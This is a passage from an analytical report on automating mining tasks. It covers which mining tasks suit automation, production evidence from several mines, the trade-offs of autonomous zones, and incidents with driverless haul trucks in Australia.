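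The scanners miss some things that a driver would notice. A driver in the cab would slow down on a rough roadway to avoid hurting their back. At the mines they visited, Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard that remote supervisors cannot feel the rough surface and may let a loader cross it too fast, which increases maintenance.

Automated hauling also works better in some mines than in others. Several mines tried automated loaders and gave them up, and Northparkes succeeded only on its third attempt. SRK's *Automation in a cave mining environment* recommends considering automation before a mine is built, because existing mines usually have to compromise. SRK is a consultancy and benefits from being hired early, but its advice fits what happened at the mine where loaders kept stopping on a tight spiral ramp.

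Trains and conveyor belts need little steering because the track or belt fixes the route. ABB's *Can automation solve mining safety risks?* recommends replacing trucks with conveyors and hoists at suitable mines. ABB, an engineering company, sells such equipment, but replacing vehicles is still a real alternative to automating them.

On ramps, the sloping roads between a mine's levels, an automated system has to plan the movements of all the trucks together as well as steer each one. Many ramps are too narrow for two trucks to pass except at certain points. If a loaded truck going up meets an empty one coming down anywhere else, one of them has to reverse. If other trucks have followed them in, the whole ramp can lock up, even if each truck is steering perfectly.

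Epiroc has extended its automation system to coordinate driverless trucks on ramps that serve several levels, as Canadian Mining Journal's *Epiroc unveils 3D automation breakthrough for underground mining* reported in January 2026. The software makes trucks pass one another at predefined points and keeps them from meeting in narrow tunnels. Epiroc developed and tested it at Agnico Eagle's Odyssey mine in Quebec. The company says the system eliminates deadlocks and delays, but neither it nor the mine gave any performance figures. The mine's superintendent of automation said more cautiously that the tests "confirm that the solution is moving in the right direction".

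### Filling the bucket

Another University of Chile thesis, *Carga autónoma y su inserción en un modelo integral de operación subterránea*, noted in 2018 that mines could buy autonomous systems for hauling and dumping but not for loading. By late 2023 the major manufacturers were offering automatic bucket filling, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick. Ruiz-del-Solar later stated that no commercial system could load in caving or sublevel stoping mines, which suggests that these products did not yet work where the rock is most difficult.

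He notes that an automated loader may fail to identify the pile, get its bucket stuck, position itself so badly that it would hit the tunnel wall, or fail to detect that the bucket has touched the pile. A map of the tunnel helps with positioning but does little for the other problems, because the pile changes each time the loader takes a bucketful.

A failed attempt to fill the bucket usually does little harm, because the loader can back out and try again, as human operators also have to. In sublevel stopes, where the operator drives by radio with a poor view past the back of the machine, Ruiz-del-Solar reports that filling a bucket properly typically takes two or three attempts. The machine can also weigh its load, which shows whether the attempt succeeded. These conditions suit learning by trial and error, and researchers have built prototypes that load and break rock with less human help.

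Fixed rock breakers also rely on a remote operator's judgement, because each boulder has a different shape and may roll when the hammer hits it.

### Drilling and charging

To extend a tunnel through hard rock, a crew drills holes in the face, fills them with explosives and blasts. It then clears the broken rock, knocks down any loose pieces and bolts the new roof before starting again. Some of these steps have been automated, but a tunnel can be extended without people at the face only if machines or remote operators can do all of them.

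A drill rig has to drill each hole at the right place, angle and depth, because the pattern determines how the rock breaks. Machines are good at this. At one mine that Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited, drillers program the pattern from the cab, start the rig and then go to set up another. At a different mine, operators supervise the rigs from an underground control room. People still change the drill bits and drive the rigs from one face to the next.

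Automated drilling runs into difficulty when the drill hits a cavity or a patch of clay, because a driller beside the rig can hear the change but a supervisor in a control room cannot. A person therefore still had to drill the difficult holes, and staff said automation was eroding the skill needed to do it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick call this "clumsy automation", Wiener's 1989 term for systems that take over the easy work and leave the hard work to people. They also heard that the rigs' designers needed to spend more time at the mine.

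By 2023, Sandvik had demonstrated a concept drill rig with no cab that drives itself, changes its own bits and senses the rock as it drills, but it was not for sale. Haight and Burgess-Limerick thought it might solve these problems if it could drill in the full range of ground conditions, which existing rigs cannot do.

Mines do not always use the equipment they could buy. *Preparación minera con equipos autónomos y semiautónomos* (2017), a thesis on El Teniente, notes that machines for remote mine preparation were already available. Crews there still did this work manually or with equipment that kept the operator at the face. The thesis tests the remote machines only in a simulation of building part of the mine.

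Charging is harder to automate than drilling. A charging robot has to find each hole, which may have partly collapsed after drilling, insert the detonator and explosive, and check that they are properly in place. ABB built a robot for this and piloted it at Garpenberg, the Swedish mine that Caldwell cites as a success of remote control and partial automation. ABB says the robot removes the need for anyone to be at the face during charging. It does not say how many holes the robot charged or how often someone had to help, so the pilot is evidence that a robot can do the job, but not that a mine can rely on one every shift.

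Mistakes in charging are also harder to correct. A hole that fails to fire can leave live explosive in the rock, and the next crew may drill into it. Nobody can fully check the result until after the blast, when broken rock covers part of the evidence.

### Bolting the roof

Roof bolts are long steel rods that hold layers of rock together and keep loose pieces from falling. A crew drills a hole in the roof, inserts a bolt, anchors it with resin, grout or a mechanical fitting, and often fastens steel mesh across the surface. Machines help with much of this, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick reported in 2023 that the automated bolting needed for automatic tunnelling in coal mines had been promised but not yet delivered. They also heard from staff at a metal mine who would like machines to reinforce the rock and knock down loose pieces.

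A robot could learn the movements of drilling a hole and pushing in a bolt. It would also have to find a sound place for the hole, notice cracks or cavities, choose a different spot if necessary and tell whether the anchor had taken hold. Checking the anchor is difficult because it is hidden in the rock. Crews can test a bolt by pulling on it, but they do not normally test every bolt this way, and one that seems firm may fail after the ground shifts.

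People would still have to supply the automated bolter and inspect its work, as they do with other automated machines. If they have to stand under the new roof to do so, automating the bolter removes only some of their exposure.

### Cutting coal

Automation has gone further in longwall mining, where the cutting machine runs along a conveyor that extends the length of the face, so its path is largely fixed. To steer the longwall as it advances, mines combine laser scanners and cameras with inertial navigation, which calculates position from the machine's own measured movements and needs no satellite signal. The system maps the face in three dimensions and continuously corrects the longwall's course. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, remote supervision of longwalls is becoming routine at several Australian mines.

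They cite a 2023 report of "fully automated underground mining face cutting" at one Chinese coal mine, but do not say how often workers had to intervene or whether the crew had left the face. The phrase could therefore describe anything from a short demonstration to daily practice. GlobalData's figures do not settle the question either. Robarts reports that China has 56 percent of the world's autonomous, automation-ready and teleoperated equipment, but that figure covers trucks, loaders and surface drills. It shows that China is automating its open pits quickly, but not how its coal faces operate.

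Continuous miners have proved much harder to automate. These machines cut coal with a rotating drum, both to drive tunnels and to mine coal in separate rooms. By the late 1990s, American government researchers were working on navigation so that operators could control continuous miners from out of sight. A quarter of a century later, Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that success with autonomous continuous miners "remains elusive". Manufacturers have automated parts of the job, such as keeping the machine on its heading. Another function lets a flexible conveyor follow the machine and match its speed.

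The difference is partly due to how the roof is supported. A longwall has movable supports, but a continuous miner leaves new roof behind it that needs bolts, so a mine cannot automate the whole cycle without automating bolting.

Shuttle cars, which carry coal away from a continuous miner, are another gap in automation. They have to line up with a machine that keeps moving, often with people working nearby. The University of Kentucky has completed a project on docking such vehicles automatically without satellite positioning, according to NIOSH, which lists the university's demonstration of an autonomous shuttle car inside a mine among its new contracts. The technology has progressed from the docking problem to an underground trial, but it is still well short of regular production.

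### Maintenance

All five maintenance operations in the inventory are manual. A breakdown may involve a leaking hose, a bent bracket or an intermittent fault, and the mechanic has to diagnose the problem before choosing a repair. The repair may then require reaching behind other parts, freeing a seized bolt or improvising when the right component is missing. Cucuzza's review identifies getting robots to maintain robots as a significant technical challenge.

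ABB says that data from a digitally connected mine can show in advance which machines need maintenance. Mechanics would still do the repairs, but they could do them in a workshop before the machines break down in a tunnel. Automation also gives mechanics more equipment to maintain, including scanners, cameras and radio equipment that a manual loader does not need.

### A test for handing over a task

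The tasks that mines have automated successfully tend to meet five conditions. The machine encounters much the same shapes and distances in every cycle. Sensors can promptly determine whether it has done the job. Nobody is nearby while it works. Errors are recoverable, meaning that they may waste time or damage equipment but don't kill anyone or leave a hidden danger. Finally, the machine has a safe way to stop, which is less common underground than people might expect.

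| Condition | Hauling and dumping | Bucket loading | Roof bolting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable geometry | Yes, on a mapped route | No, the pile keeps changing | No, each stretch of roof is different |
| Measurable success | Yes, by position | Yes, by weighing the load | Only partly, because the rock hides the bolt |
| Nobody nearby | Yes, in a closed zone | Yes, in a closed zone | Seldom, because crews work around the face |
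| Recoverable errors | Usually | Usually, by trying again | Often not, because a bad bolt may fail later |
| Safe way to stop | Usually | Usually | Only if people keep out from under the roof |

Hauling normally meets all five conditions. Loading fails only the geometry condition, so a remote operator can supply the missing judgement while the mine keeps people away from the machine. Bolting has trouble with all five. To automate it, a mine would need a better drill arm, a way to check the bolts, and a way to keep everyone out until the check is done.

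The test is derived from the tasks it explains, so fitting them is weak evidence for it. Less clear-cut cases provide somewhat better evidence. Longwall cutting has repeatable geometry and measurable progress, but much of the crew is still underground and a methane explosion is not a recoverable error. Mines have automated the steering and kept people supervising, as the test would suggest. Face drilling meets the first condition only in good ground, and operators have to take back control of automated rigs when the ground is bad.

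Drilling also shows that a mine shouldn't hand a task over to machines permanently, because the same rig might run alone at one face and need a driller at the next. A mine can also make a task easier to automate by closing a tunnel to people, straightening a tight corner or adding a sensor for something it couldn't measure before.

A task that meets the five conditions is a good candidate for automation, but establishing how often the machine will fail requires evidence from the machine itself.

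### The most dangerous work is often the hardest to automate

Bolting and charging put people close to newly exposed rock, where a fall is most likely, and are also among the jobs that machines do least well. Both problems arise because nobody knows exactly how the new ground will behave, which endangers the crew and leaves a robot without the repeatable conditions it needs. By the time hauling starts, other people have removed much of this uncertainty by driving the tunnel, bolting its roof and mapping it, often at some risk to themselves.

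Some tasks that are easy to automate are also dangerous. According to Ruiz-del-Solar, manufacturers gave loaders special attention partly because they work in high-risk areas and partly because a mine's output depends directly on them. Vehicles also kill people. ABB says that fires, explosions and floods once caused most deaths in Australian mines but now cause fewer than one in five, and on that basis argues for concentrating on vehicles and crushing injuries. ABB sells products for that purpose, and its figures do not separate underground mines from surface mines. They are still a reason not to read the inventory's risk index as a count of deaths.

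But the inventory does show that companies have invested mostly in automating production and transport, while people do at least 29 high-risk operations manually. A company that ranks projects mainly by output will tend to start with loaders and trucks, because an extra hour of hauling delivers ore immediately. The benefit of safer bolting is harder to quantify in a budget, even if it matters more to the crew.

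Remote control could resolve part of this conflict. An operator could judge the roof from further back and control the bolting machine from there, as loader operators already do at the draw point. The machine would need cameras and sensors good enough to replace what the crew now sees, hears and feels, and a way to load bolts and mesh without someone walking up to it. This would be difficult, but it wouldn't require a machine that can assess the rock by itself. For the most dangerous work at the face, moving operators further away is therefore a more realistic first goal than replacing them.

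## Production records and the cost of keeping people and machines apart

Hauling is the part of a loader's cycle that machines do best, so any gain from automation should show up first in the tonnes that loaders deliver. Managers at El Teniente track their loaders with a set of standard measures, which Espinoza Jara (2021), in *Simulación del nivel de producción de una mina panel caving al incorporar*, defines in a thesis on semi-autonomous loaders. Together they give one loader's daily output:

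tonnes per day = 24 × A × U × (60 / c) × p

Availability, A, is the share of the day in which the loader is fit to run. Utilization, U, is the share of that time it spends loading, hauling and dumping. The length of one cycle in minutes is c, and the payload in tonnes is p. A driverless loader can therefore carry less per trip than one with a driver and still move more ore if it works for more of the day.

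### Payloads and cycle times at Kiruna

Muhammad Tariq's 2026 thesis compares the loads and cycle times of manual and semi-autonomous loaders at Kiruna, an iron ore mine in northern Sweden owned by the mining company LKAB. It covers about 1.4 million loading cycles. Luleå University of Technology reports that neither type of machine consistently outperformed the other. The manual loaders carried slightly more on average, the semi-autonomous ones had shorter cycles in some parts of the mine, and performance varied considerably from one area to the next.

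A loader on a short route with finely broken rock will look better than one on a long route with boulders, whoever is driving. An earlier thesis, *LHD operations in sublevel caving mines* (Tariq, 2024), dealt with this by matching locations. Kiruna uses sublevel caving, in which crews drive parallel tunnels called crosscuts through the ore and blast the rock above them one ring, or fan of drill holes, at a time. Tariq took payloads and cycle times from the mine's central database, but only from places where both types of loader had worked in the same crosscut, at the same ring and with the same ore pass. In these records, the manual loaders carried an average of 0.34 tonnes more, though the difference was not consistent across the mine.

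That gap is less than 2 percent of what one of these loaders can carry, and it could come from differences between the machines. Around early 2021, according to International Mining, Kiruna's six autonomous loaders included at least three Sandvik machines rated at 21 tonnes and two Epiroc machines rated at 18. The 3-tonne difference between those models is almost nine times the gap Tariq found between manual and semi-autonomous loading. Unless he also matched the loaders by size, a slightly different mix of models in the manual fleet could explain the whole gap he found.

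Comparing loaders at the same location does not fully control for the rock either, because the broken rock at a ring changes as loaders remove it, and a supervisor may prefer to send a driver when boulders start to appear. Tariq studied boulders by filming loader buckets, but at Malmberget, another LKAB mine, so the footage cannot show which of Kiruna's loaders handled more of them. With 1.4 million cycles, even a small difference in the averages is unlikely to be due to chance, but a large sample does not correct a bias in which loader goes where. The university's own summary is that the level of automation alone cannot explain productivity, because geology, ore and working practices also matter.

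Payload and cycle time also leave out the hours when a loader isn't working. An earlier Luleå thesis, *Dependability assurance for automatic load haul dump machines*, looked at why manual and automatic loaders stood idle. The operating environment caused 75 percent of the stops, faults in the machines caused 21.5 percent, and the automation equipment installed in the mine caused 3.5 percent. These are shares of the number of stops, so a few long automation failures could still have caused more than 3.5 percent of the lost time. Even so, better driving software would have prevented few of the stops.

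### More hours at Northparkes

Extra working hours were worth much more than extra payload at Northparkes, where automation succeeded on the third attempt. *Mining automation human-systems integration* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2017) reports that the mine began trying out teleoperated and later automated loaders in 1998 and started to install its present Sandvik system in 2010. Drivers have to leave their loaders at the end of a shift and get clear before a blast, but operators in a surface control room can keep the loaders working through both. The mine's daily tonnage rose by 23 percent.

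This is a before-and-after figure, and one of the study's four authors managed the mine's loader automation project. It is also larger than shift changes alone would normally explain. If a mine loses an hour at each of two shift changes a day, working through both raises its production time from 22 hours to 24, or by 9 percent. Time saved around blasts would have to account for much of the rest, unless the mine was also improving in other ways.

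Mining Monthly's *Underground automation leader reaps benefits* gives company figures that show a similar pattern. The semi-autonomous loaders moved slightly more per hour than manually driven ones, but most of the gain came from using them for more of the day. Annual output rose 18 percent, from 5.5 million to 6.5 million tonnes, and the loaders' operating costs fell by 23 percent, partly because of reduced wear. The higher output can't be attributed to the loaders alone, since it also depends on the crushers and the processing plant.

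Results from the two mines suggest that a remotely filled bucket carries a little less, but the loader can run for longer. The mine gains overall, because a loader that works 15 hours a day would need less than 20 extra minutes to make up for the 0.34 tonnes missing from each bucket at Kiruna.

### Installations that fell short

Codelco's early installations did not deliver the expected extra hours. Espinoza Jara reproduces the targets and results for a Sandvik system at El Teniente and for trials of two other manufacturers' loaders at Andina, another Codelco mine. All date from 2014 or earlier.

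| Measure | El Teniente, Sandvik | Andina, Caterpillar | Andina, Atlas Copco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnes per working hour | 183 (target 237) | 265 (target 300) | 352 (target 480) |
| Availability | 79% (target 80%) | 55% (target 80%) | 54% (target 80%) |
| Utilization | 63% (target 86%) | – | – |
| Tonnes per shift | 6,134 (target 9,656) | 1,434 (target 2,250) | 1,715 (target 4,200) |
| Share of the tonnage target | 64% | 64% | 41% |

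The loaders at El Teniente were in working order almost exactly as often as planned. They missed their tonnage targets because they spent less of that time moving rock than planned and moved less of it per hour. The single loaders at Andina broke down or needed maintenance far more than expected.

Codelco introduced semi-autonomous loaders in Diablo Regimiento, another part of El Teniente, in 2005 and withdrew them by 2007 because they could not reach the projected output. The company had based its projections on simulations that left out some of the interruptions of a working mine. Later installations did better. In a year-long test that began in late 2017, two loaders in a closed zone of three tunnels achieved about 85 percent availability and five to six productive hours per shift.

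One mine gave up on automation because its loaders kept stopping on a tight spiral ramp. Extra hours could not have fixed this, since the machines could not complete the cycle reliably. Syama, a gold mine in Mali, is at the other extreme and is highly automated. Its driverless fleet is a technical achievement, but it does not show that the machines move more ore than drivers would.

Published results probably overstate the benefits of automation. A mine that abandons a system has little reason to write a case study about it, and the manufacturer has even less. The 8 percent gain from automatic bucket filling, for example, is Sandvik's own figure. A buyer would learn more about how a system will perform from the utilization figures of several mines over a full year, including those that stopped using it.

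Reyes Valenzuela (2022), in *Diseño para operación con equipos autónomos en explotaciones mineras por hundimiento de*, concludes that automation in caving mines has drastically reduced the hours people spend exposed to danger but has not raised productivity as much as expected. He attributes the shortfall to stoppages. The system halts when people or crewed machines need to be in the area, when construction work gets in the way of production, and sometimes when a rock fallen from a bucket lies in a loader's path.

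### What an autonomous zone does

Most of these stoppages follow from the way mines keep people safe, which is to shut the machines in. According to Ruiz-del-Solar, the system that encloses an autonomous zone has five functions:

- It keeps unauthorized people and equipment out.
- It detects anyone who gets in without permission and any other breach.
- It prevents an autonomous machine from leaving unexpectedly.
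- It gives autonomous machines a controlled way in.
- It gives people and crewed machines a controlled and safe way in when they have a problem to clear.

Espinoza Jara describes how engineers planned to do this at Andes Norte, a new section of El Teniente. A loader would enter through a registration zone, a stretch of tunnel with a motorized gate and warning light at each end, and switch there from manual to semi-autonomous mode. A sensor would be placed before each gate, at the loader's stopping distance plus 10 percent, so that a loader that crossed it by mistake could brake in time. Heaps of rock 1.75 metres high, with mesh up to the roof, would close the tunnels on the side where crews were still building the mine.

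The plan grades barriers separately for people and for machines. People can duck under a low-security barrier but would need a tool to get through a high-security one. For loaders, a low-security barrier works only if the loader's own control system works. A high-security barrier has separate sensors, so a fault that sends a loader the wrong way does not also disable the barrier.

Closing off part of a mine affects people who don't work with loaders. Before Northparkes installed its present system, representatives of everyone affected spent three days working out what it would change, and found that it would affect every underground task. According to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, one consequence was that crews could no longer enter or pass through a section where autonomous loaders were running.

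### Why one blocked draw point can stop a whole level

Caved rock does not always break small enough, so a boulder or an arch of jammed rock can block a draw point. A crew then has to go in and blast it loose. The loaders work in parallel tunnels called production drives, and a connecting tunnel joins the drives at one end. The crew uses this tunnel to reach the blockage, and the loaders use it to move between drives.

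Under what Ruiz-del-Solar calls static confinement, the zone's boundary is fixed and every autonomous loader inside it stops while people are there. If the gates stand only at the edge of the zone, nothing inside would physically separate the crew from a loader turning out of another drive. The mine therefore stops them all, including loaders hundreds of metres away. When a loader breaks down inside the zone, the others must wait until a crew has removed it.

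The blasting itself takes very little of this time. In Codelco's planning figures for Andes Norte, the crew needs about 1.3 minutes to drill a blocked point and 1.7 minutes to load the explosive. Isolating the area takes 25 minutes, and ventilating it and handing it back take another 20. The total is 48 minutes for a single blocked point, excluding travel.

It makes sense to wait for several blockages and clear them in one visit. In Espinoza Jara's model of a static zone, a drive counts as blocked only when at least 70 percent of the draw points due for work that day have jammed. The two clearing crews go in only when at least a fifth of the active drives are blocked and the number of blocked drives is even, so that both crews have work. Until the crews go in, the jammed draw points produce nothing.

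### The simulation of 16 drives

Dynamic confinement would let the boundary between people and machines move with the work. Sensors such as laser barriers would act as virtual gates that a central system could switch on and off. That system would receive the positions of all the people and machines, assign each tunnel to one or the other from moment to moment, and raise an alarm if either crossed a boundary.

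Espinoza Jara simulated a production level with 16 drives, based on the layout of Andes Norte and a plan to extract 35,000 tonnes a day. He compared a static zone with two dynamic versions and ran each 50 times. His simulation moves from one event to the next, such as a loader reaching an ore pass, a draw point jamming or a machine breaking down, and applies rules to decide what everyone does.

| | Static | Moderate dynamic | Intensive dynamic |
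|---|---|---|---|
| Loaders in other drives while a crew works | All stop | Keep working, except in the drives next to the crew | Keep working, and avoid only the stretch beside the crew in neighbouring drives |
| Connecting tunnel | Closed to loaders | Closed to loaders along the crew's route until the crew leaves | Closed to loaders only while the crew travels through it |
| Utilization | 55% | 74% | 81% |
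| Change in production | – | +35% | +47% |
| Loaders needed for the plan | 14 | 10 | 9 |

Ruiz-del-Solar reports that time lost to interference fell from 24 percent to between 5 and 7 percent. The loaders don't drive faster or carry more, so the gain in production comes entirely from the additional working time. Raising utilization from 55 to 74 percent increases working time by 35 percent, and raising it to 81 percent increases it by 47 percent.

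Several of the model's assumptions help them. Every bucket holds 11.1 tonnes and takes half a minute to fill, plus ten seconds of manoeuvring, although filling a real bucket can take several attempts. A remote operator is always free to fill it, which would be hard to guarantee when one person looks after several loaders. Crews clear every blockage at the first attempt, and a maintenance crew is always available. Construction never interferes with production, even though Reyes Valenzuela names it as one of the main causes of stoppages. The model also ends at the ore passes, so it cannot show whether the trains and crushers below could handle 47 percent more ore.

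One assumption works the other way. All the simulated loaders stop for an hour at each shift change, so the model leaves out the benefit that Northparkes got from automation. A mine that worked through shift changes would have higher output under any of the three versions.

Andes Norte was not yet producing when Espinoza Jara wrote, so he had no operating data to test the model against. He checked the static version against the project's own plans and some figures from other parts of El Teniente, but the dynamic versions have no real counterpart to check against. Simulations can mislead, as they did at Diablo Regimiento, where Codelco relied on ones that left out interruptions and then abandoned the loaders when they fell short. The 35 to 47 percent is best read as an estimate of how much a static zone could reduce production at a mine that otherwise runs smoothly. Ruiz-del-Solar, who advocates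 dynamic zones, supervised the thesis and co-wrote the journal paper on the subject, *Improving productivity in block/panel caving* (Espinoza, Mascaró and colleagues, 2022). A trial by someone with less invested in the idea would be valuable.

The simulation cannot show whether a dynamic zone is safe, because it measures only tonnes and hours. Espinoza Jara verified the program by checking that loaders and crews obeyed the rules for closing routes. If a simulated loader entered a tunnel that a crew was using, he could correct the programming error and run the program again, but in a real mine the same event could kill someone.

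A moving boundary can also fail in ways that a locked gate cannot. The central system has to track everyone's position, and each position it receives is slightly wrong and slightly out of date. An empty loader moving at the model's speed of 13.5 kilometres an hour travels almost four metres in one second. Ruiz-del-Solar's design allows for this by drawing an ellipse around each person and machine, which is larger when the position is less certain. He also wants duplicate sensors, as well as procedures for network, sensor and software failures and for people who break the rules, but this safety work still has to be done.

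### The pressure to let people and machines mix

A static zone protects people by discouraging entry, since letting anyone in reduces production. If the real gain is even half what the simulation predicts, a mine that relaxed the rule could get substantially more ore from the same loaders, or the same ore from fewer of them. That is a strong reason to develop dynamic zones properly, but it also tempts mines to use them before they are ready.

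One way to reduce the cost of keeping people and machines apart is to have them work at different times, as Reyes Valenzuela proposes. In his design for a mine producing 40,000 tonnes a day, autonomous machines have the tunnels to themselves for 16 hours, and people do everything else in the remaining eight. He calculates that this would meet the targets for both production and construction. The total cost would be 1.8 percent lower than that of a conventional mine with drivers, a difference too small to mean much in a design study. On those figures, the case for the arrangement is that it reduces exposure to danger at no extra cost. However, people would have to finish their work by a fixed hour, and a crew that ran late would delay the mine's production.

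A mine can also send in a machine instead of people to clear a blockage. Pettersson and Raschperger (2024), in *Real life simulations in target environment as a means to optimize on*, simulated six loaders over a ten-hour shift in which a boulder blocks one draw point after the first hour. In one version, the mine takes four minutes to redraw the safety boundary so that staff can enter that drive, while the other five loaders keep working. The mine loses about 3,000 tonnes, or 16 percent of its output for the shift. In the other version, an operator remotely drives a mobile rock breaker to the boulder, and the loader moves to a different draw point in the same drive. The job takes 40 minutes, and the mine loses 110 tonnes.

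Pettersson works for the manufacturer Epiroc, and the comparison favours the machine because the drive stays closed for the rest of the shift, nearly nine hours, once staff enter it. The idle loader would have moved about 340 tonnes an hour, so if a crew had reopened the drive after two hours, the mine would have lost about 700 tonnes, still six times the loss with the rock breaker. The first version also suggests that a mine can avoid stopping a whole level by dividing the zone into separate drives with fixed boundaries. This would recover part of the lost production without tracking everyone's position.

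Espinoza Jara found a smaller gain from automating the fixed rock breakers at the ore passes. In his model, loaders sometimes have to wait for a remote operator to take control of a breaker. Autonomous breakers cut the time lost to boulders by 62 percent and raised production by 6 percent. Better machines of this kind would give people fewer reasons to enter the zone.

But people would still have to enter to recover broken-down loaders, take samples and repair the tunnels. For each of these jobs, the mine has to stop the loaders, postpone the work or let people in while the machines are running. If the loaders stop, a manager will see the lost production in that day's tonnage, but letting people in may cause no harm for years, until a sensor fails or someone takes a wrong turn.

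## What incident reports show

Most published incidents with driverless mining machines happened at surface mines in Australia. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched internationally for sufficiently detailed reports but could get them only from Australian jurisdictions. In an open pit, people drive water carts, graders and light vehicles on the same roads as the autonomous trucks, whereas underground mines usually stop their loaders before letting anyone into the area where they work. The surface reports are therefore a poor guide to the safety of today's underground loaders, but they show what could happen if mines let people and machines mix underground.

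### Sixty-one incidents in Western Australia

Western Australia's mining regulator published short summaries of incidents that mines reported to it between January 2010 and May 2021. In these summaries, Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 61 incidents involving automated machines, all at surface mines. Driverless haul trucks accounted for 53 and drill rigs for eight.

| Cause | Incidents | Example |
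|---|---|---|
| Someone drove another vehicle into a truck's path | 18, including 7 collisions | A water cart driver misread a map display at night and stopped three metres from a truck |
| A truck lost traction on a wet road | 10 | A truck slid on a ramp and rolled onto its side |
| A mechanical or electrical part of a truck failed | 10 | A truck braked hard and went out of control |
| Someone entered a wrong boundary | No total | A drill rig crossed into an area where people were working |
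| Someone mistook or changed a machine's mode by accident | No total | A worker calibrating a truck switched it to manual, and it ran up a bank of loose rock |
| A truck lost communications | No total | Two trucks moved while workers were boarding them |

Some incidents had more than one cause, and others had little to do with automation, such as smoke from a tyre.

The slides on wet roads are the best evidence for keeping a driver. In July 2017, an empty autonomous truck was going down a curved, overwatered ramp at 47 kilometres an hour when its rear wheels lost their grip. The control system braked, slowing it to 9 kilometres an hour while it was still in its lane. The truck then strayed from its programmed path, which triggered emergency braking, and it slid into the roadside bank. Engineers concluded from the truck's data that it had operated as designed, but *Human Aspects of Automation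 and New Technology in Mining* points out that emergency braking may not be the best response to a slide.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick think an alert, experienced driver would probably have noticed such a road and slowed down. They add that nobody knows whether autonomous trucks slide more often than trucks with drivers. A driverless truck has traction control, but it depends on people elsewhere to notice the rain and lower its speed limit. In March 2019, a storm moved quickly over Jimblebar, an iron ore mine owned by BHP, and an empty truck slid into the path of a loaded one. According to ATN's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions*, BHP confirmed that it had not applied its speed restrictions because the weather changed suddenly. A driver in each truck could have slowed down without waiting for an instruction.

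The largest group of incidents, 18 conflicts between trucks and other vehicles, gives less support to human control. A driver in the truck might have prevented some of them, but in every case a person had driven the other vehicle into the truck's path. The drivers of these other vehicles have a screen that shows where the trucks are about to go. Several misread it, and one was looking at the screen instead of the road. In January 2018, another driver went through a junction less than ten metres from a turning truck and carried on without reporting it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that this driver was relying on the truck to stop. The truck did stop, but it might have slid on a wet road, and they think someone could plausibly die if a driver relied on a truck to stop in those conditions.

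People can also make mistakes in the control system that workers on the ground then correct. In May 2018, someone gave an autonomous drill rig an incorrect boundary. The rig could not detect the error, and it crossed a line of cones into an area where a crew was drilling. Workers saw it coming and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres from a drill with a person on board.

### Trucks that moved unexpectedly

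In December 2019, two autonomous trucks lost communications at an open pit, and the mine sent two workers to move them manually. The trucks were in "exception" mode, in which they had braked but could resume work by themselves. The workers' light vehicles were transmitting their positions, which created a safety bubble that held the trucks still. When the workers switched off the light vehicles, the bubble disappeared and the trucks returned to autonomous mode. One truck moved forward as a worker entered the cab, and he braked and switched it to manual. The other sounded its horn and moved as the second worker was about to board, and he stepped out of the way.

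Only the communications link had failed. The workers needed the truck to be suspended, but it was only waiting. Lights on each truck showed its mode, but neither worker noticed them, and earlier communications faults may have made such stops seem routine. The regulator, WorkSafe WA, recommended in *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) that mines clearly define the states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognizable in the field. It also asked mines to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control, which would keep a person in command without anyone having to climb the ladder.

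A similar gap caused a collision in October 2018. An autonomous truck had stopped on a ramp, and the mine set up a single lane for others to pass it. A worker climbed in, started the truck and drove it into the path of another truck coming from behind. Taking manual control created the danger because the restarted truck took some time to begin broadcasting its position, and the approaching truck's control system did not register that it had moved. The driver got no warning of this delay.

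Haight and Burgess-Limerick use both incidents to argue that a mine can't find all its risks by listing the parts that might fail. It also has to examine what happens when the parts work correctly but people don't know what the machine will do next.

### Jimblebar, 2014

The first well-documented collision between an autonomous truck and a vehicle with a driver happened at Jimblebar on the night of 16 August 2014. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes the sequence of events without naming the mine. A control room operator directed the truck to turn right at a junction and drive round a loop so that an excavator could load it. The junction and the loop were in the control system, but nobody had signposted the junction or marked it on the ground.

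A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen showing the truck's path but was not fully aware of where the truck was going. The truck turned, and its sensors detected the water cart in its path, but at about 40 kilometres an hour it could not stop in time. The water cart driver tried to get out of the way and suffered minor injuries in the collision. The truck was badly damaged.

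People helped cause the collision before the truck's sensors had anything to detect. One person ordered the turn, and others had opened a road without telling the drivers who would meet trucks on it. The regulator faulted the mine's procedures for planning and assigning roads. A driver in the truck could have seen the water cart approaching and waited before turning. The truck could also have made the turn safely with no one on board if the water cart driver had known about the junction.

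Automation had also divided up knowledge that a single truck driver would have had. The control room operator knew the route, and the water cart driver could see the road.

### Christmas Creek, 2019

On 11 February 2019, an autonomous truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine reversed into a parked one. Nobody was in either truck. Fortescue's chief executive said the collision "was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system" (Burton, 2019, *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*).

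The West Australian newspaper gave a more detailed account, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote. The truck was reversing when it lost its wireless connection and stopped. When the connection returned, the truck's laser scanner detected the parked truck behind it, and it stayed where it was. Then it reversed into the parked truck. Neither this account nor the regulator's one-line summary explains why it moved again.

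Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that some kind of communications error clearly occurred between the truck and the control room. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because the 2020 mining journal item they cite, *Industry Directions*, only repeats the claim that people "believed" the wireless connection had dropped out, in almost the same words as an earlier news report, *Not so autonomous*. Burton notes that The West Australian cited no sources for its report that the truck had backed into the other truck, though the regulator's summary confirms that detail.

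If the newspaper was right about the laser scanner, the system had the information it needed and still moved the truck. A driver who knew about the parked truck would have had an obvious reason not to reverse. But drivers also back into things they have forgotten or cannot see, and someone in the control room may have played a part in restarting this truck. Without the results of Fortescue's investigation, it is unclear whether human control would have prevented the collision or contributed to it. The case does show that a machine that stops safely when it loses its connection can still cause a collision when the connection comes back. That risk also applies underground, where radio coverage is patchier.

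### Wilpinjong, 2019

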